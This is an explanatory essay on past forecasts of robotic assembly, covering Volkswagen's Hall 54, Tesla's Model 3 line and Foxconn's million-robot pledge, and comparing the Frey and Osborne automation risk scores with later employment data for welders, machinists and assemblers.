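The 1977 and 1979 workshop surveys covered touch and force as well as vision. The average answers were:

| Sensor | On sale (1977 survey) | On half of new robots (1977 survey) | On sale (1979 survey) | Share of new robots in 1985 (1979 survey) |
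|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1977 | 1983 | 1980 | 38% |
| Force in one direction | 1979 | 1986 | 1980 | 19% |
| Force in several directions | 1981 | 1988 | 1983 | 11% |

The dates for first sale were roughly right. Ayres and Miller listed force sensing among the features on the market in 1980, and simple on-off touch sensors were also available. But the surveys defined touch so loosely that a switch detecting whether a part was present would qualify. Ayres and Miller wrote that commercial robots did not yet have anything more sensitive. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted when robots with "touch" would go on sale but wrongly expected them to be able to fit a door seal.

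The forecasts of how many robots would have these sensors look too high. In 1977, the experts' average forecast was that half of new robots would have touch by 1983. By 1979 they had become less optimistic and expected 38 percent in 1985. An exact check isn't possible because shipment totals for 1985 don't show how many robots had sensors, but very few of the robots in use in 1981 had any.

The participants also changed their minds about which sensors mattered. In 1977 they ranked touch first among six sensors for its immediate economic benefit in assembling small parts, but in 1979 they ranked it fifth and put simple vision first. One participant in the earlier survey suspected that few people really knew what was needed, because hardly anyone had tried these jobs with robots. The assembly group in 1977 knew of only one factory where robots were doing assembly, which belonged to the Italian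 firm Olivetti.

Robot makers at the 1977 workshop said their machines might be able to assemble small parts cost-effectively in two to five years, between 1979 and 1982, if the parts arrived the right way round. Researchers at the University of Rhode Island were working to remove that condition, and they expected that picking jumbled parts out of a bin would be economically competitive for some uses within five years. Neither forecast broadly came true on time. Ayres and Miller wrote in late 1981 that commercial robots still couldn't handle randomly oriented parts, and Hunt and Hunt still described assembly as a promise for the future in 1983.

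### General Motors and the PUMA

GM's planners were more confident, and expected to have 5,000 assembly robots by 1990. The company had helped Unimation develop a robot for assembly work, the Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly (PUMA), which came out in 1978. Its designer, Victor Scheinman, had built robot arms at Stanford University, and led the touch and force group at the 1979 workshop.

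GM wanted an arm that took up about as much room as a person, so that robots and people could work next to each other on the same line. Most parts in a car weigh only a few pounds, so the arm did not need to be strong. The PUMA could return to a stored position to within about 0.1 mm. That was three times better than was typical in 1980, but more than five times the clearance of the Draper bearings.

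The PUMA became a standard machine in research laboratories and did some light factory work, but it did not take over the assembly line. Its size, strength and accuracy suited assembly, but it needed parts in known positions, and a standard PUMA could not detect whether a connector had clicked into place.

GM also built whole plants around automation. The best known, on the border between Detroit and Hamtramck, opened in 1985 with driverless carts to deliver parts and about 260 robots. Production stayed well below plan for months. In widely repeated stories about the plant, robots painted one another and welded car doors shut. Robots later did both painting and welding very well, so these stories are better evidence of a rushed start than of any limit on what robots could do.

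GM kept robots for welding and painting but had less success automating assembly. Heßler (2014), in *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung*, a history of Volkswagen's attempt, notes that GM also had a "rude awakening" with automated assembly, a phrase that is the title of Maryann Keller's 1989 book about the company. By 1989, the average American plant had automated only 1.5 percent of assembly. That average includes other carmakers, but it makes a large success at GM unlikely.

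GM also had evidence that it could save labor by organizing work differently. In 1984 it and Toyota reopened an old GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. The plant used Toyota's methods and relatively little new automation, and soon needed far fewer hours of labor per car than GM's traditional plants.

### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen got much further with Hall 54, which it opened at Wolfsburg in 1983 to assemble the Golf and Jetta. Jürgens reports that the company had agreed with its union to automate 25 percent of assembly. Hall 54 reached that level when the worldwide average was below 5 percent. Volkswagen's managers were worried about rising wages and believed that Japanese carmakers were ahead because of their robots, although Japanese final assembly was still largely manual, at least at Toyota.

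According to Heßler, the machines in Hall 54 installed the engine and gearbox, the fuel tank, the battery and the exhaust. They also put on drive belts, bent and attached brake lines, tightened screws and laid the spare wheel in the trunk. Jürgens found that robots made up only 2.5 percent of the automated equipment, although newspapers wrote about robots replacing assembly workers. Most of the other equipment was purpose-built machinery of the kind that car plants had used for decades in other departments.

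About 4,000 people worked in assembly after the change, down from 5,000. Of these, 85 ran the automated lines and diagnosed faults, which took a year and a half of training, and 130 maintained and repaired the machines. Another 60 only placed parts where the machines could reach them. Despite the lost jobs, Volkswagen's workers had little reason to fear layoffs because they had strong employment protection.

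The lines kept stopping, and production engineers nicknamed the place *Hölle 54*, or Hell 54. The engineer in charge said that the robots worked only if everything fit to a tenth of a millimeter, and often it did not. A bolt that the body shop had welded slightly out of place could stop the assembly line. A badly cut screw could too, because the machine could not detect the defect and drove the screw in anyway. Sensors then turned on a red light, but a person had to find and fix the problem.

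Hall 54 therefore had some of the sensing the workshops had forecast, but hardly any of the error recovery. Heßler argues that the machines could not make practical decisions from experience, such as judging whether a screw was usable. In 1984, Volkswagen's employee magazine suggested that machines able to observe their surroundings, analyze them and react might exist in as little as 20 years. Twenty years later, Wolfsburg's assembly was no more automated than it had been in the 1990s.

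Jürgens puts more weight on the growing variety of cars. The purpose-built machines could handle only a few versions, and Volkswagen's planners had underestimated how quickly the number of models and optional extras would grow. The company had to make major changes within a few years. Hall 54 missed its targets for productivity and cost, and Volkswagen abandoned the concept in 1997.

Under these explanations, Volkswagen needed better parts or machines that could recover from errors if the main problem was bad parts and poor fits, but machines that were easier to reprogram if it was variety. After 1997 it replaced much of the old machinery with robots, on parallel lines that could each build every version of the car. Automation rose only slightly, to about a third. This suggests that inflexible machinery was not the only obstacle, though the evidence is weak because by then Volkswagen cared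 more about smooth production than about further automation.

At Wolfsburg, the share of body shop workers who did manual jobs such as welding and finishing fell from 35 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 2015. In assembly, the share doing manual jobs fell only from 73 to 69 percent. The 2015 figures cover only the Golf, so the comparison isn't exact.

Other carmakers had similar trouble. Fiat's highly automated plant at Cassino, Italy, had long stoppages in the 1980s, and its productivity and quality were lower than Fiat had expected. Facing a labor shortage in the late 1980s, Toyota automated much of the assembly at its Tahara plant in Japan, but it judged the result a failure and dismantled the equipment. Toyota considered its Kyushu plant, where it concentrated on better working conditions, a success. In 2018, it presented a new assembly hall with one robot as a model for the future.

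### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla had this history to learn from when it began making the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in 2017. It built the car in Fremont, in the building where GM and Toyota had run NUMMI. According to Gardnerweb's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*, Tesla planned to use robots in final assembly and expected them to lower costs. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had boasted that robots would give Tesla an advantage over established carmakers.

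Tesla aimed to build 500,000 cars a year by 2018. In October 2017, Fortune (2017) calculated that it would need nearly 450 years to fill about 450,000 Model 3 orders at its current rate, which is about 1,000 cars a year, or three a day. Tesla had promised 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but BGR reported that it later moved the date to June 2018.

In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his, as Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* reported. He said Tesla had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work. Tesla also added a much less automated assembly line in a large tent outside the factory, and built 5,000 cars in the last week of June.

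No percentage is available to compare the Model 3 line with Hall 54. Some of the line's problems were also outside final assembly. The conveyor belts moved parts around the factory, and Tesla had serious trouble making battery packs. But one of Musk's examples closely fits the manipulation bottleneck. Tesla had built a machine to lay soft fiberglass mats on the battery packs, but it was bad at picking up the mats. The company then found that the car didn't need the mats, and got rid of both the mats and the machine.

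Tesla remained committed to automation. *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (Morris, 2018) describes a call with investors in which managers said that using less automation would raise the company's profit margin. A letter to shareholders just before the call still described automation as central to Tesla's plans. These statements could both be true if Tesla expected automation to save money later, but the promised savings had been part of the original case for automating the Model 3 line.

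### How much is automated now

People still do most final assembly in 2026. The estimated 20 to 35 percent automation in Western Europe is close to the level at Wolfsburg in the 1990s. Robots commonly do a few jobs with large, rigid parts, such as setting windshields and mounting wheels. Some carmakers are also testing humanoid robots.

Robots have become able to do a few more assembly jobs. In 2019 Volkswagen began routinely using a robot to install the headliner, the large panel that lines the inside of the roof, in the electric Golf. Autocar Professional's *Volkswagen automates installation of headliner in the e-Golf* (2019) called this a world first. The robot worked at a showcase factory in Dresden where Volkswagen tried out new methods, so its success didn't show that it would be economical on a line making a car a minute.

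Volkswagen's more recent goals show how little the overall level of automation has changed. The production chief for its planned Trinity plant told the trade magazine Assembly that assembly was "still 90 percent manual work" and that the new plant would automate 20 to 30 percent. He was presumably describing the industry in general, or counting differently from the source of the one-third figure for Wolfsburg. The plant was due to open in 2026, but its target was about the same as the 25 percent that Hall 54 had reached in 1983. Volkswagen decided in 2023 not to build the plant.

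### Changing the car to suit the machine

Participants in the 1977 workshop thought much of the difficulty came from the products themselves. Engineers had designed parts for people to assemble, and redesigning them for robots could make automatic assembly practical and economical. A designer can add bevels, replace several screws with one clip, or arrange the parts so they all go in from above.

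Fiat successfully designed an engine for machines to assemble. The FIRE (Fully Integrated Robotised Engine) went on sale in 1985, and Fiat made versions of it for more than thirty years. Fiat also struggled with automated final assembly at Cassino in the 1980s, so its general skill at automation doesn't fully explain the engine's success. An engine is much easier for robots to assemble than a whole car. Its main parts are rigid pieces of metal with accurately machined surfaces, and one engine can go into several models, so the factory makes very large numbers of nearly identical copies.

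Volkswagen's plan for the Trinity plant also depended on redesign. The company wanted to replace about 50 parts with one, partly by casting large sections of the car in a single piece. Using fewer parts leaves less manual work, which can make a robot harder to justify. It can also raise the automation percentage without any new robots. Suppose assembly takes 100 steps, and machines do 10 of them. If a redesign removes 50 manual steps, machines do 10 of the remaining 50, and automation doubles to 20 percent.

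Tesla already casts large sections of the underbody, but Jürgens says these castings mainly replace welds that robots were already making. In 2023, Tesla patented a more ambitious method of building and fitting out large sections of the car separately, then joining them near the end. Workers or robots could then reach the inside of each section without going through a door opening. Tesla also offers fewer versions of its cars than older carmakers do, and Jürgens thinks this may do more for automation than any new machine, since variety was one of the main problems in Hall 54. He cites a projection that a car might eventually need only one hour of labor, compared with about 10 hours reported for Tesla's method in 2021. He doubts that carmakers can rely on such figures yet, because few companies have used the new methods on a large scale and little data exists on their cost.

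## Assembly of phones and other electronics

Machines place hundreds of tiny components on a phone's circuit board, much faster than any person could. People then fit the board into the case along with the battery, cables, screen and screws. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots within three years, but in 2019 it had about 100,000.

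### Placing components on circuit boards

Until the 1980s, most electronic components had wire legs. A worker or a machine pushed the legs through holes in a circuit board, and solder held them in place. The legs bent easily, and the components came in many shapes. Manufacturers then redesigned most components as small flat packages that sit on the surface of the board, an approach called surface-mount technology.

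A printer spreads solder paste through a stencil onto the metal pads of a circuit board, where the components will go. A placement machine picks up the components with vacuum nozzles and sets them on the paste. The board then passes through an oven that melts the solder, and a camera checks the result.

The components arrive on reels of tape, each in its own pocket and all facing the same way. The tape serves as a fixture, because the machine moves it forward one pocket at a time and the next component is always in the same place. A camera photographs each component while the nozzle holds it, and the controller corrects any small shift or rotation. Many of the remaining errors disappear in the oven, where the surface tension of the melted solder pulls small components toward the middle of their pads.

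Fast placement machines handle tens of thousands of components an hour. A worker with tweezers who took five seconds over each component would place 720 an hour, so a machine placing 36,000 an hour would do the work of 50 people. Some components in a phone are only 0.4 mm long and 0.2 mm wide, and people could hardly place those reliably at any speed.

A new board needs a new stencil, a new program and different reels of parts, but the same machines can assemble it. The same resistor package can go into a phone, a car or a washing machine. Electronics makers can therefore change their boards often without losing much of what they spent on automation.

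### Cables, screws and glue

Assembling a smartphone takes about 70 to 80 handling steps, and people do roughly 50 to 55 of them, according to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026). The paper's data come from press and industry reports, so these numbers are rough. The automated steps it lists are all circuit-board work: placement, soldering and optical inspection. People thread flat, flexible cables through narrow channels and snap them into connectors. They also insert soft battery packs, position adhesive and rubber gaskets, attach the screen and back cover, and look for scratches.

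By this count, people do about 70 percent of the steps, but the percentage depends heavily on what counts as a step. Placing all the components on a board counts as one step here. If a phone had 500 components and each placement were a separate step, machines would do about 90 percent of the steps.

Robots have trouble with screws, even though screws are rigid and all alike and so look easier to handle than cables. A robot has to pick up each screw at the right angle and line it up with the hole, using several cameras. Apple's screws were so small that robots could not measure the force they used to drive them in, according to a 2020 investigation by The Information, quoted in MacDailyNews (2020). A robot that can't measure the force may strip a thread or leave a screw loose without detecting it.

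In 2012 Apple executives watched a video of an experimental Foxconn line on which robots cut, polished and partly assembled iPads, The Information reported. Apple set up its own automation lab in California that year. AppleInsider's *How Apple learned automation can't match human skill* says the lab aimed to halve the labor on the production line, which meant removing about 15,000 workers at peak times. The machines couldn't apply glue precisely enough or reliably detect problems with screws, and Apple closed the lab in 2018.

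Apple also installed an automated line in a Chinese factory in 2014 to fit the screen, keyboard and trackpad into a new MacBook. The conveyor ran erratically and equipment kept breaking down. Apple abandoned the line and launched the laptop months late. David Bourne, who worked with Foxconn on automation, said, "when something breaks, God knows what happens". Bourne was one of the two researchers who had expected unattended machine tools to diagnose and recover from their own errors by 2010.

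### Foxconn's million robots

Terry Gou, Foxconn's founder and chairman, forecast at the end of July 2011 that the company would replace some of its workers with a million robots to cut rising labor costs and improve efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *One Million Robots to Take Over Jobs of Foxconn Workers* gives the timetable as 10,000 robots already in use, 300,000 the next year and a million in three years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Huge employer in China makes big step toward robots* gives three to five years, so the latest deadline would be 2016.

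| Year | Robots forecast | Robots reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | | 10,000 |
| 2012 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 2014 | 1,000,000 | |
| 2016 | | 40,000 |
| 2019 | | 100,000 |

The reported numbers may not all cover the same things. The 2012 figure, from CoRo Blog's *The truth about Foxconn's Foxbot industrial robots*, is for robots Foxconn had built. The 2016 figure is for installed Foxbots, the company's own make, according to *iPhone Manufacturer Foxconn Aims for Full Automation of Chinese Factories* (Morris, 2016). Foxconn expected to build about 10,000 a year, according to Evertiq's *The Foxbot's are coming*. At that rate it would have had 70,000 Foxbots in 2019, so AppleInsider's figure of 100,000 for that year probably includes other makes, unless production sped up. None of these differences could explain a shortfall of 90 percent or more.

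The forecast was implausible even given what was known in 2011. About 1,035,000 industrial robots were in use worldwide at the time. Foxconn's total would have had to more than quadruple every year for three years. Even Joseph Engelberger, one of the most optimistic American forecasters of the early 1980s, had expected growth of only 35 percent a year.

Installing the robots would also have taken far more engineers than Foxconn had. Ren Luo, who directed a robotics center in Taiwan, argued in NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots* that each robot needs at least ten engineers, from design to maintenance, so a million robots would need ten million engineers. That overstates the need, since one engineer can work on many robots. But Ilian Bonev, the robotics professor who wrote the CoRo Blog article, found that Foxconn had only recently chosen 28 technical schools to teach people to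 use Foxbots.

The price of the robot arm was probably a smaller obstacle. Bonev reported that a Foxbot cost $20,000 to $25,000, about half as much as other brands, though a million of them would still have cost at least $20 billion before integration. Quality may have mattered more. *Foxconn robots unsuitable for iPhone assembly, new design coming* (Payne, 2014) relayed a Chinese report that the first Foxbots were not precise enough for Apple's products.

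Gou made another forecast in February 2015, when he said robots and automation would probably do 70 percent of Foxconn's assembly-line work in three years, according to CIO's *Foxconn expects robots to take over more factory work*. A few months later he said the press had misquoted him, and that robots would take over 30 percent of the manpower in five years, as TechCentral.ie's *Foxconn CEO backpedals on robot takeover* reported. The 70 percent forecast looks badly wrong, since people were still doing about 70 percent of smartphone assembly steps in 2026. The 30 percent forecast is harder to check because Gou did not say how he would measure manpower.

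Some reports at the time suggested much faster change. *iPhone Maker Foxconn Has Replaced 60,000 Human Jobs with Robots* (Snyder, 2016) quoted an official who said that robots had allowed one Foxconn factory to go from 110,000 workers to 50,000. If each robot displaced two workers, as Hunt and Hunt assumed for American factories, that factory alone would have needed 30,000 robots. Foxconn had only about 40,000 Foxbots in all its factories at the end of 2016, so other causes, such as fewer orders or moving production elsewhere, probably account for some of the lost jobs.

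Foxconn had about 1.2 million employees around the time of the 2011 announcement, and Fang and colleagues put its workforce at over a million in 2026. Headcount is a poor measure of automation because Foxconn's output and product mix also changed, but the company clearly still depends on a very large number of people.

### A new model every year

Phone makers replace their products quickly, so automation has little time to pay for itself. Fang and colleagues write that a phone has a life of 12 to 18 months, and that each new model requires four to eight weeks of rearranging, programming and testing the line. AppleInsider reports that training workers to assemble a new design is much easier and quicker than redesigning an automated line.

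Suppose a robot installation saves a factory $50,000 a year. The arm costs $40,000, and the factory can reuse it. The grippers, fixtures and programs cost $60,000 and fit only one model. Suppose also that the installation saves nothing during a six-week changeover at the start of each model.

| Life of each model | Labor saved per model | Tooling and programs per model | Net saving per model |
|---|---|---|---|
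| 12 months | $44,000 | $60,000 | −$16,000 |
| 18 months | $69,000 | $60,000 | $9,000 |
| 6 years | $294,000 | $60,000 | $234,000 |

With a new model every year, the factory loses money even if the arm is free. With a new model every 18 months, it needs about six and a half years to recover the price of the arm. Faster changeovers would help only a little in this example. Even if the changeover took no time, a year's saving of $50,000 would not cover $60,000 of tooling and programs.

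Seasonal demand makes the problem worse. Apple's suppliers need far more workers just after a launch than later in the year, and they can hire temporary workers for those months. A robot needed only for the peak sits idle afterward. Apple also moves production between suppliers, which would be harder if each had to install a new automated line every year.

Long debugging is costly for the same reason. If a phone assembly line needed nearly ten months of testing, as the Chinese offshore welding robot did, the phone would have only a few months left on sale by the time the line was ready.

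AppleInsider concludes that these business reasons matter more than the technical ones. They help explain why a firm would not automate a task that a robot could do, but Apple's MacBook line failed before it had made even one model successfully. Car models last for years, yet people still install the wiring by hand. Short product cycles therefore seem to be an additional obstacle, strongest for tasks that need different tooling for every product.

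### Electronics robots in 2025 and 2026

*China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025, 16 percent more than the year before. That was 27 percent of China's installations, the largest share of any industry. The industry was also the largest buyer worldwide in 2024, with 128,899 robots, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). At the 2025 rate, the whole industry in China would need more than ten years to install the million robots that Gou expected at one company.

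These figures show that electronics firms keep finding profitable uses for robots, but they are weak evidence about final assembly. Robots are counted by the customer's industry, and the electronics industry includes makers of many things besides phones. Even in a phone factory, a robot may polish cases, load test equipment or move boards between machines. Circuit-board placement machines generally don't count as industrial robots, because they do only one kind of job, so the most automated part of the industry may barely appear in the totals.

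In its recent statements, Foxconn describes particular projects but gives no new company-wide target to compare with the million. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, to put AI-guided robots into its American factories. Intrinsic's chief executive said this was "not a pilot" but would not say how much either company was investing (Gordon, 2025, *Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and Nvidia supplier Foxconn will join forces*).

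A year later, Foxconn reported early results from using AI in injection molding, computer-controlled machining, circuit-board production and scheduling (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide*). Machines already did all of these jobs except scheduling. At its annual technology show, the company emphasized industrial and medical robots over humanoid ones (Liao, 2026, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*).

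The most informative results come from Foxconn's work with the chip designer NVIDIA on AI servers. The two companies said in October 2026 that robots had improved the success rates of critical assembly steps, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). The robots assemble trays for testing servers before delivery. They install a busbar, a metal bar that carries power, and fasten it with screws at 16 points. They also plug in four connectors with cables attached. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) gives the results:

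| Task | Success rate | Time taken | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the busbar | Over 95% | 160 seconds | 99.5% in 124 seconds |
| Plug in connectors | 90–95% | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four cables |

At 40 seconds each, four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. If the success rate applies to each connector separately, all four would go in correctly on only 66 to 81 percent of trays. NVIDIA acknowledged that the system was not ready for mass use, partly because the two arms had trouble coordinating while plugging in connectors. It chose adaptable robots because server designs change quickly and volumes are fairly small, so a fixed line would not be worthwhile.

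Robots are also getting better at the tasks that Apple's lab failed to automate. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that wheeled humanoid robots in Foxconn's factories were fastening screws while controlling the force, though it gave no success rate. Tom's Hardware reported that in another NVIDIA project, robots learned to push a graphics card into its slot while AI agents studied the failures and rewrote the training software. If AI could reprogram a line this way for each new phone, short product cycles would be less of an obstacle to automation, but the factory would still have to pay for any new grippers and fixtures.

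Fang and colleagues, who all work for both a robotics company and universities, expect robots to remove the need for a large assembly workforce in consumer electronics in five to eight years. They rate today's robots at 0.70 for dexterity, 0.30 for adapting to new tasks, 0.99 for reliability and 0.40 for combining touch with vision. They estimate that large workforces would become unnecessary once robots reached about 0.92 for dexterity, 0.70 for adapting and just over 0.995 for reliability. They give no measurements to support any of these numbers, so all of them are assumptions.

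The dexterity score is also hard to reconcile with their count of assembly steps. They calculate that a score of 0.92 would leave people about 6 of 75 steps. By the same arithmetic, today's score of 0.70 should leave people 22 or 23, but they report that people do 50 to 55. Perhaps the score measures what robots can do and the count reflects what firms have found worth automating. If so, better robots might not be enough to meet the five-to-eight-year forecast, because firms already leave people about 30 steps that robots could do.

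## Occupation risk scores and what happened to jobs

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated, for each of 702 American occupations, the probability that computers and robots could take over the whole job. Welders got 94 percent, machinists 65 percent and team assemblers 97 percent. The United States has since gained welders and lost machinists, and it has about as many assemblers as before. The scores were estimates of what machines could do, but employment also depends on cost and demand, so the scores could be right even though employment didn't follow them.

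### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, worked at Oxford University. With other machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what each job involves. They marked an occupation 1 if they thought existing computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labeled only the occupations they felt surest about.

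To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they chose nine O\*NET traits that they expected to make a job hard to automate:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
- **Creativity:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- **Social skill:** perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

O\*NET rates how much of each trait a job needs. For manual dexterity, its examples of low and high levels are screwing in a light bulb and performing open-heart surgery. A statistical model then compared each occupation's nine ratings with those of the 70 labeled occupations. An occupation that resembled those marked 1 got a probability near 100 percent, and one unlike any of the 70 got a probability near 50 percent.

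Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, 100 times. Given one occupation that the experts had marked 1 and another marked 0, the model ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the experts' labels followed a pattern in the nine traits, but not that the labels were right, because the model would have learned any mistake the experts made consistently.

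The model's probabilities also conflicted with some of the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that the experts labeled restaurant servers 0, but the model gave them a 94 percent probability, the same as welders. The experts labeled surveyors 1, but the model gave them 38 percent. Frey and Osborne wanted the model to correct mistaken labels, but the experts had felt sure of these. If the experts were right about servers, the nine traits leave out something important about the job.

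### The scores for the three trades

Frey and Osborne scored several occupations within each trade:

| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Team assemblers | 97% |
| Electrical and electronic equipment assemblers | 95% |
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 94% |
| Operators of computer-controlled machine tools | 86% |
| Machinists | 65% |
| Programmers of computer-controlled machine tools | 36% |

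"The Future of Employment" classified occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70 percent as high risk, and 47 percent of American workers were in such occupations. Among machining jobs, it rated programming the hardest to automate, but AI has since made more progress with programming than with clamping and measuring parts.

The high scores for assemblers are surprising, because Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation. They wrote that robots were unreliable when a task varied slightly from one repetition to the next and had trouble recovering from mistakes, and they doubted that engineers would fully solve these problems within two decades. But the occupations they scored as most automatable needed more dexterity, on average, than the ones they scored as least automatable:

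| Average O\*NET rating | Low-risk occupations | Medium-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |

The model may still have given a job a lower risk score for requiring dexterity, all else being equal. But low-risk jobs differed from the rest mainly in needing more creativity and social skill, and assemblers need little of either. The model rated assemblers as slightly easier to automate than welders, the reverse of what robot users reported in the 1981 Carnegie Mellon survey.

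Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs could be automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", which would mean between 2023 and 2033. In slides for a talk, Osborne gave the date as 2030.

### Employment since 2012

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs in the same occupations, though its categories have changed. These are approximate totals:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Jobs in 2012 | Recent count |
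|---|---|---|---|
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 94% | about 360,000 | about 450,000 (2024) |
| Machinists | 65% | about 400,000 | 288,300 (2025) |
| Assemblers and fabricators of all kinds | 97% for team assemblers | about 1.7 million | about 1.9 million (2024) |

Demand explains some of the growth. American manufacturing employed about 12 million people in 2012 and almost 13 million in 2024, after losing millions of jobs in the previous decade, partly to Chinese imports. Welders also work in construction and repair. Frey and Osborne deliberately left out such changes and considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010.

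The fall in the number of machinists is harder to interpret because some of them may be doing much the same work under another title. Someone who sets up and runs a computer-controlled lathe could count as a machinist or as an operator of computer-controlled tools, depending on how the employer describes the job. The government revised its occupation codes in 2018 and moved those operators into a category that also covers materials other than metal and plastic. The bureau also stopped counting team assemblers separately, so only the total for all assemblers is comparable over the whole period.

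The bureau's projections were not very accurate either. It bases them on expected demand in each industry and the industry's past mix of occupations. For 2012 to 2022, it expected all three groups to grow by less than 10 percent. Welders grew faster than that, and machinists declined. It later projected that the number of assemblers would fall by about 14 percent between 2016 and 2026, but there was little sign of this by 2024. For 2024 to 2034, it projected growth of about 2 percent for welders and a slight decline for machinists and toolmakers.

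### What the employment figures can test

A high score would be correct if robots could do all of a welder's tasks, even if they cost too much for anyone to use. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public opposition as reasons adoption might be slow. So the growing number of welders does not refute the 94 percent score.

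But they went beyond this limit when they wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-probability jobs "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also expected most of the remaining employment in production jobs to shrink over the following decades. The employment figures are relevant to those claims, and so far they show no such decline for welders and assemblers.

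What machines can do is a better test of the scores. An occupation counted as automatable only if machines could do all its tasks, and in 2026 robots still could not reliably fit wiring into a car or weld in every part of a shipyard. If that is still true in 2033, the scores for welders and assemblers will have been wrong by that definition.

Even so, two wrong scores would be weak evidence against the other 700. The two scores aren't independent, because one mistake about manipulation could have raised the scores of every factory job at once. If they were independent, predictions with probabilities of 94 and 97 percent would both fail only about once in 550 times (0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018).

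### Jobs or tasks

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation. But in a survey of adults' skills and work, only 24 percent of those clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

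Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn therefore scored individual workers instead of occupations. They used the survey to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks people reported doing, and calculated a new probability of automation for each person. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability above 70 percent, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. The average share across 21 countries was also 9 percent, with a low of 6 percent in South Korea and a high of 12 percent in Austria.

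The gap looks larger than the disagreement is, because both figures depend on the 70 percent cutoff. If a new method lowers a thousand workers' scores from 72 percent to 68 percent, all of them leave the high-risk group, though their estimated risk has hardly changed. Methods that average over many personal details tend to pull extreme scores toward the middle. The 9 percent figure is also based on Frey and Osborne's own scores, so it still reflects any error the original experts made about a whole trade.

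Frey and Osborne replied that they had also considered tasks when they labeled the 70 occupations. They objected that the new estimates used workers' personal characteristics, such as sex and education. If a machine can drive a taxi, it makes no difference whether the driver it replaces has a doctorate. This objection is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about job titles. Two team assemblers can have very different jobs if one snaps together rigid plastic parts and the other threads cables through a car door.

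### Comparing machines with job requirements

Stuart Elliott tried to rely less on experts' opinions about whole occupations. In *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes reading articles from 2003 to 2012 in one magazine on AI and one on robotics. He recorded what the machines in them could do in language, reasoning, vision and movement. He also looked for the machines' limits, to guard against too much optimism.

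Elliott then compared these abilities with O\*NET's ratings of what jobs require. O\*NET uses a scale of 1 to 7 and gives sample tasks for levels 2, 4 and 6, so he could compare a robot that grasped lettuces with tasks that people do at work. He judged the research systems to be at about level 4 in all four areas, and roughly 81 percent of American jobs required no more than that.

Anyone can check the articles and dispute how Elliott rated a particular machine, which is harder to do with a yes-or-no label for an occupation. He also explained why new techniques appear in research articles well before most employers use them, often by several decades. The machines need refining, and firms have to invest and learn.

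Elliott pointed out two weaknesses himself. A list of abilities may leave out ones that people take for granted, such as the common sense a receptionist needs when a visitor makes a strange request. It may also miss ways to do a task without a listed ability. The cotton gin removed seeds from cotton without imitating human fingers, and spot-welding robots worked without sight.

A research article also doesn't show that a machine is reliable enough for a factory. And the articles described many separate machines, while a worker needs all of the job's abilities at once. The 81 percent is therefore closer to the share of jobs that researchers had begun to work on than to the share that machines could do.

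### Measured effects of robots on jobs

Economists have also measured what happened to employment where firms installed robots. *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (Dizikes, 2020) describes the best-known American study, in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local areas between 1990 and 2007. They examined whether employment and wages did worse in areas with more of the industries that were adopting robots, above all car manufacturing.

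"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimated that each additional robot removed about 6.6 jobs in the area where it was installed, but only 3.3 nationally. The national figure is lower because robots make goods cheaper, which benefits people and businesses elsewhere. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent.

Hunt and Hunt's figure of two displaced workers per robot included only those whose tasks the robot took over. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures also include jobs lost at other businesses, such as shops where laid-off workers used to spend money. American firms added almost exactly one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007, so their estimate implies a loss of about 3.3 jobs per 1,000 workers.

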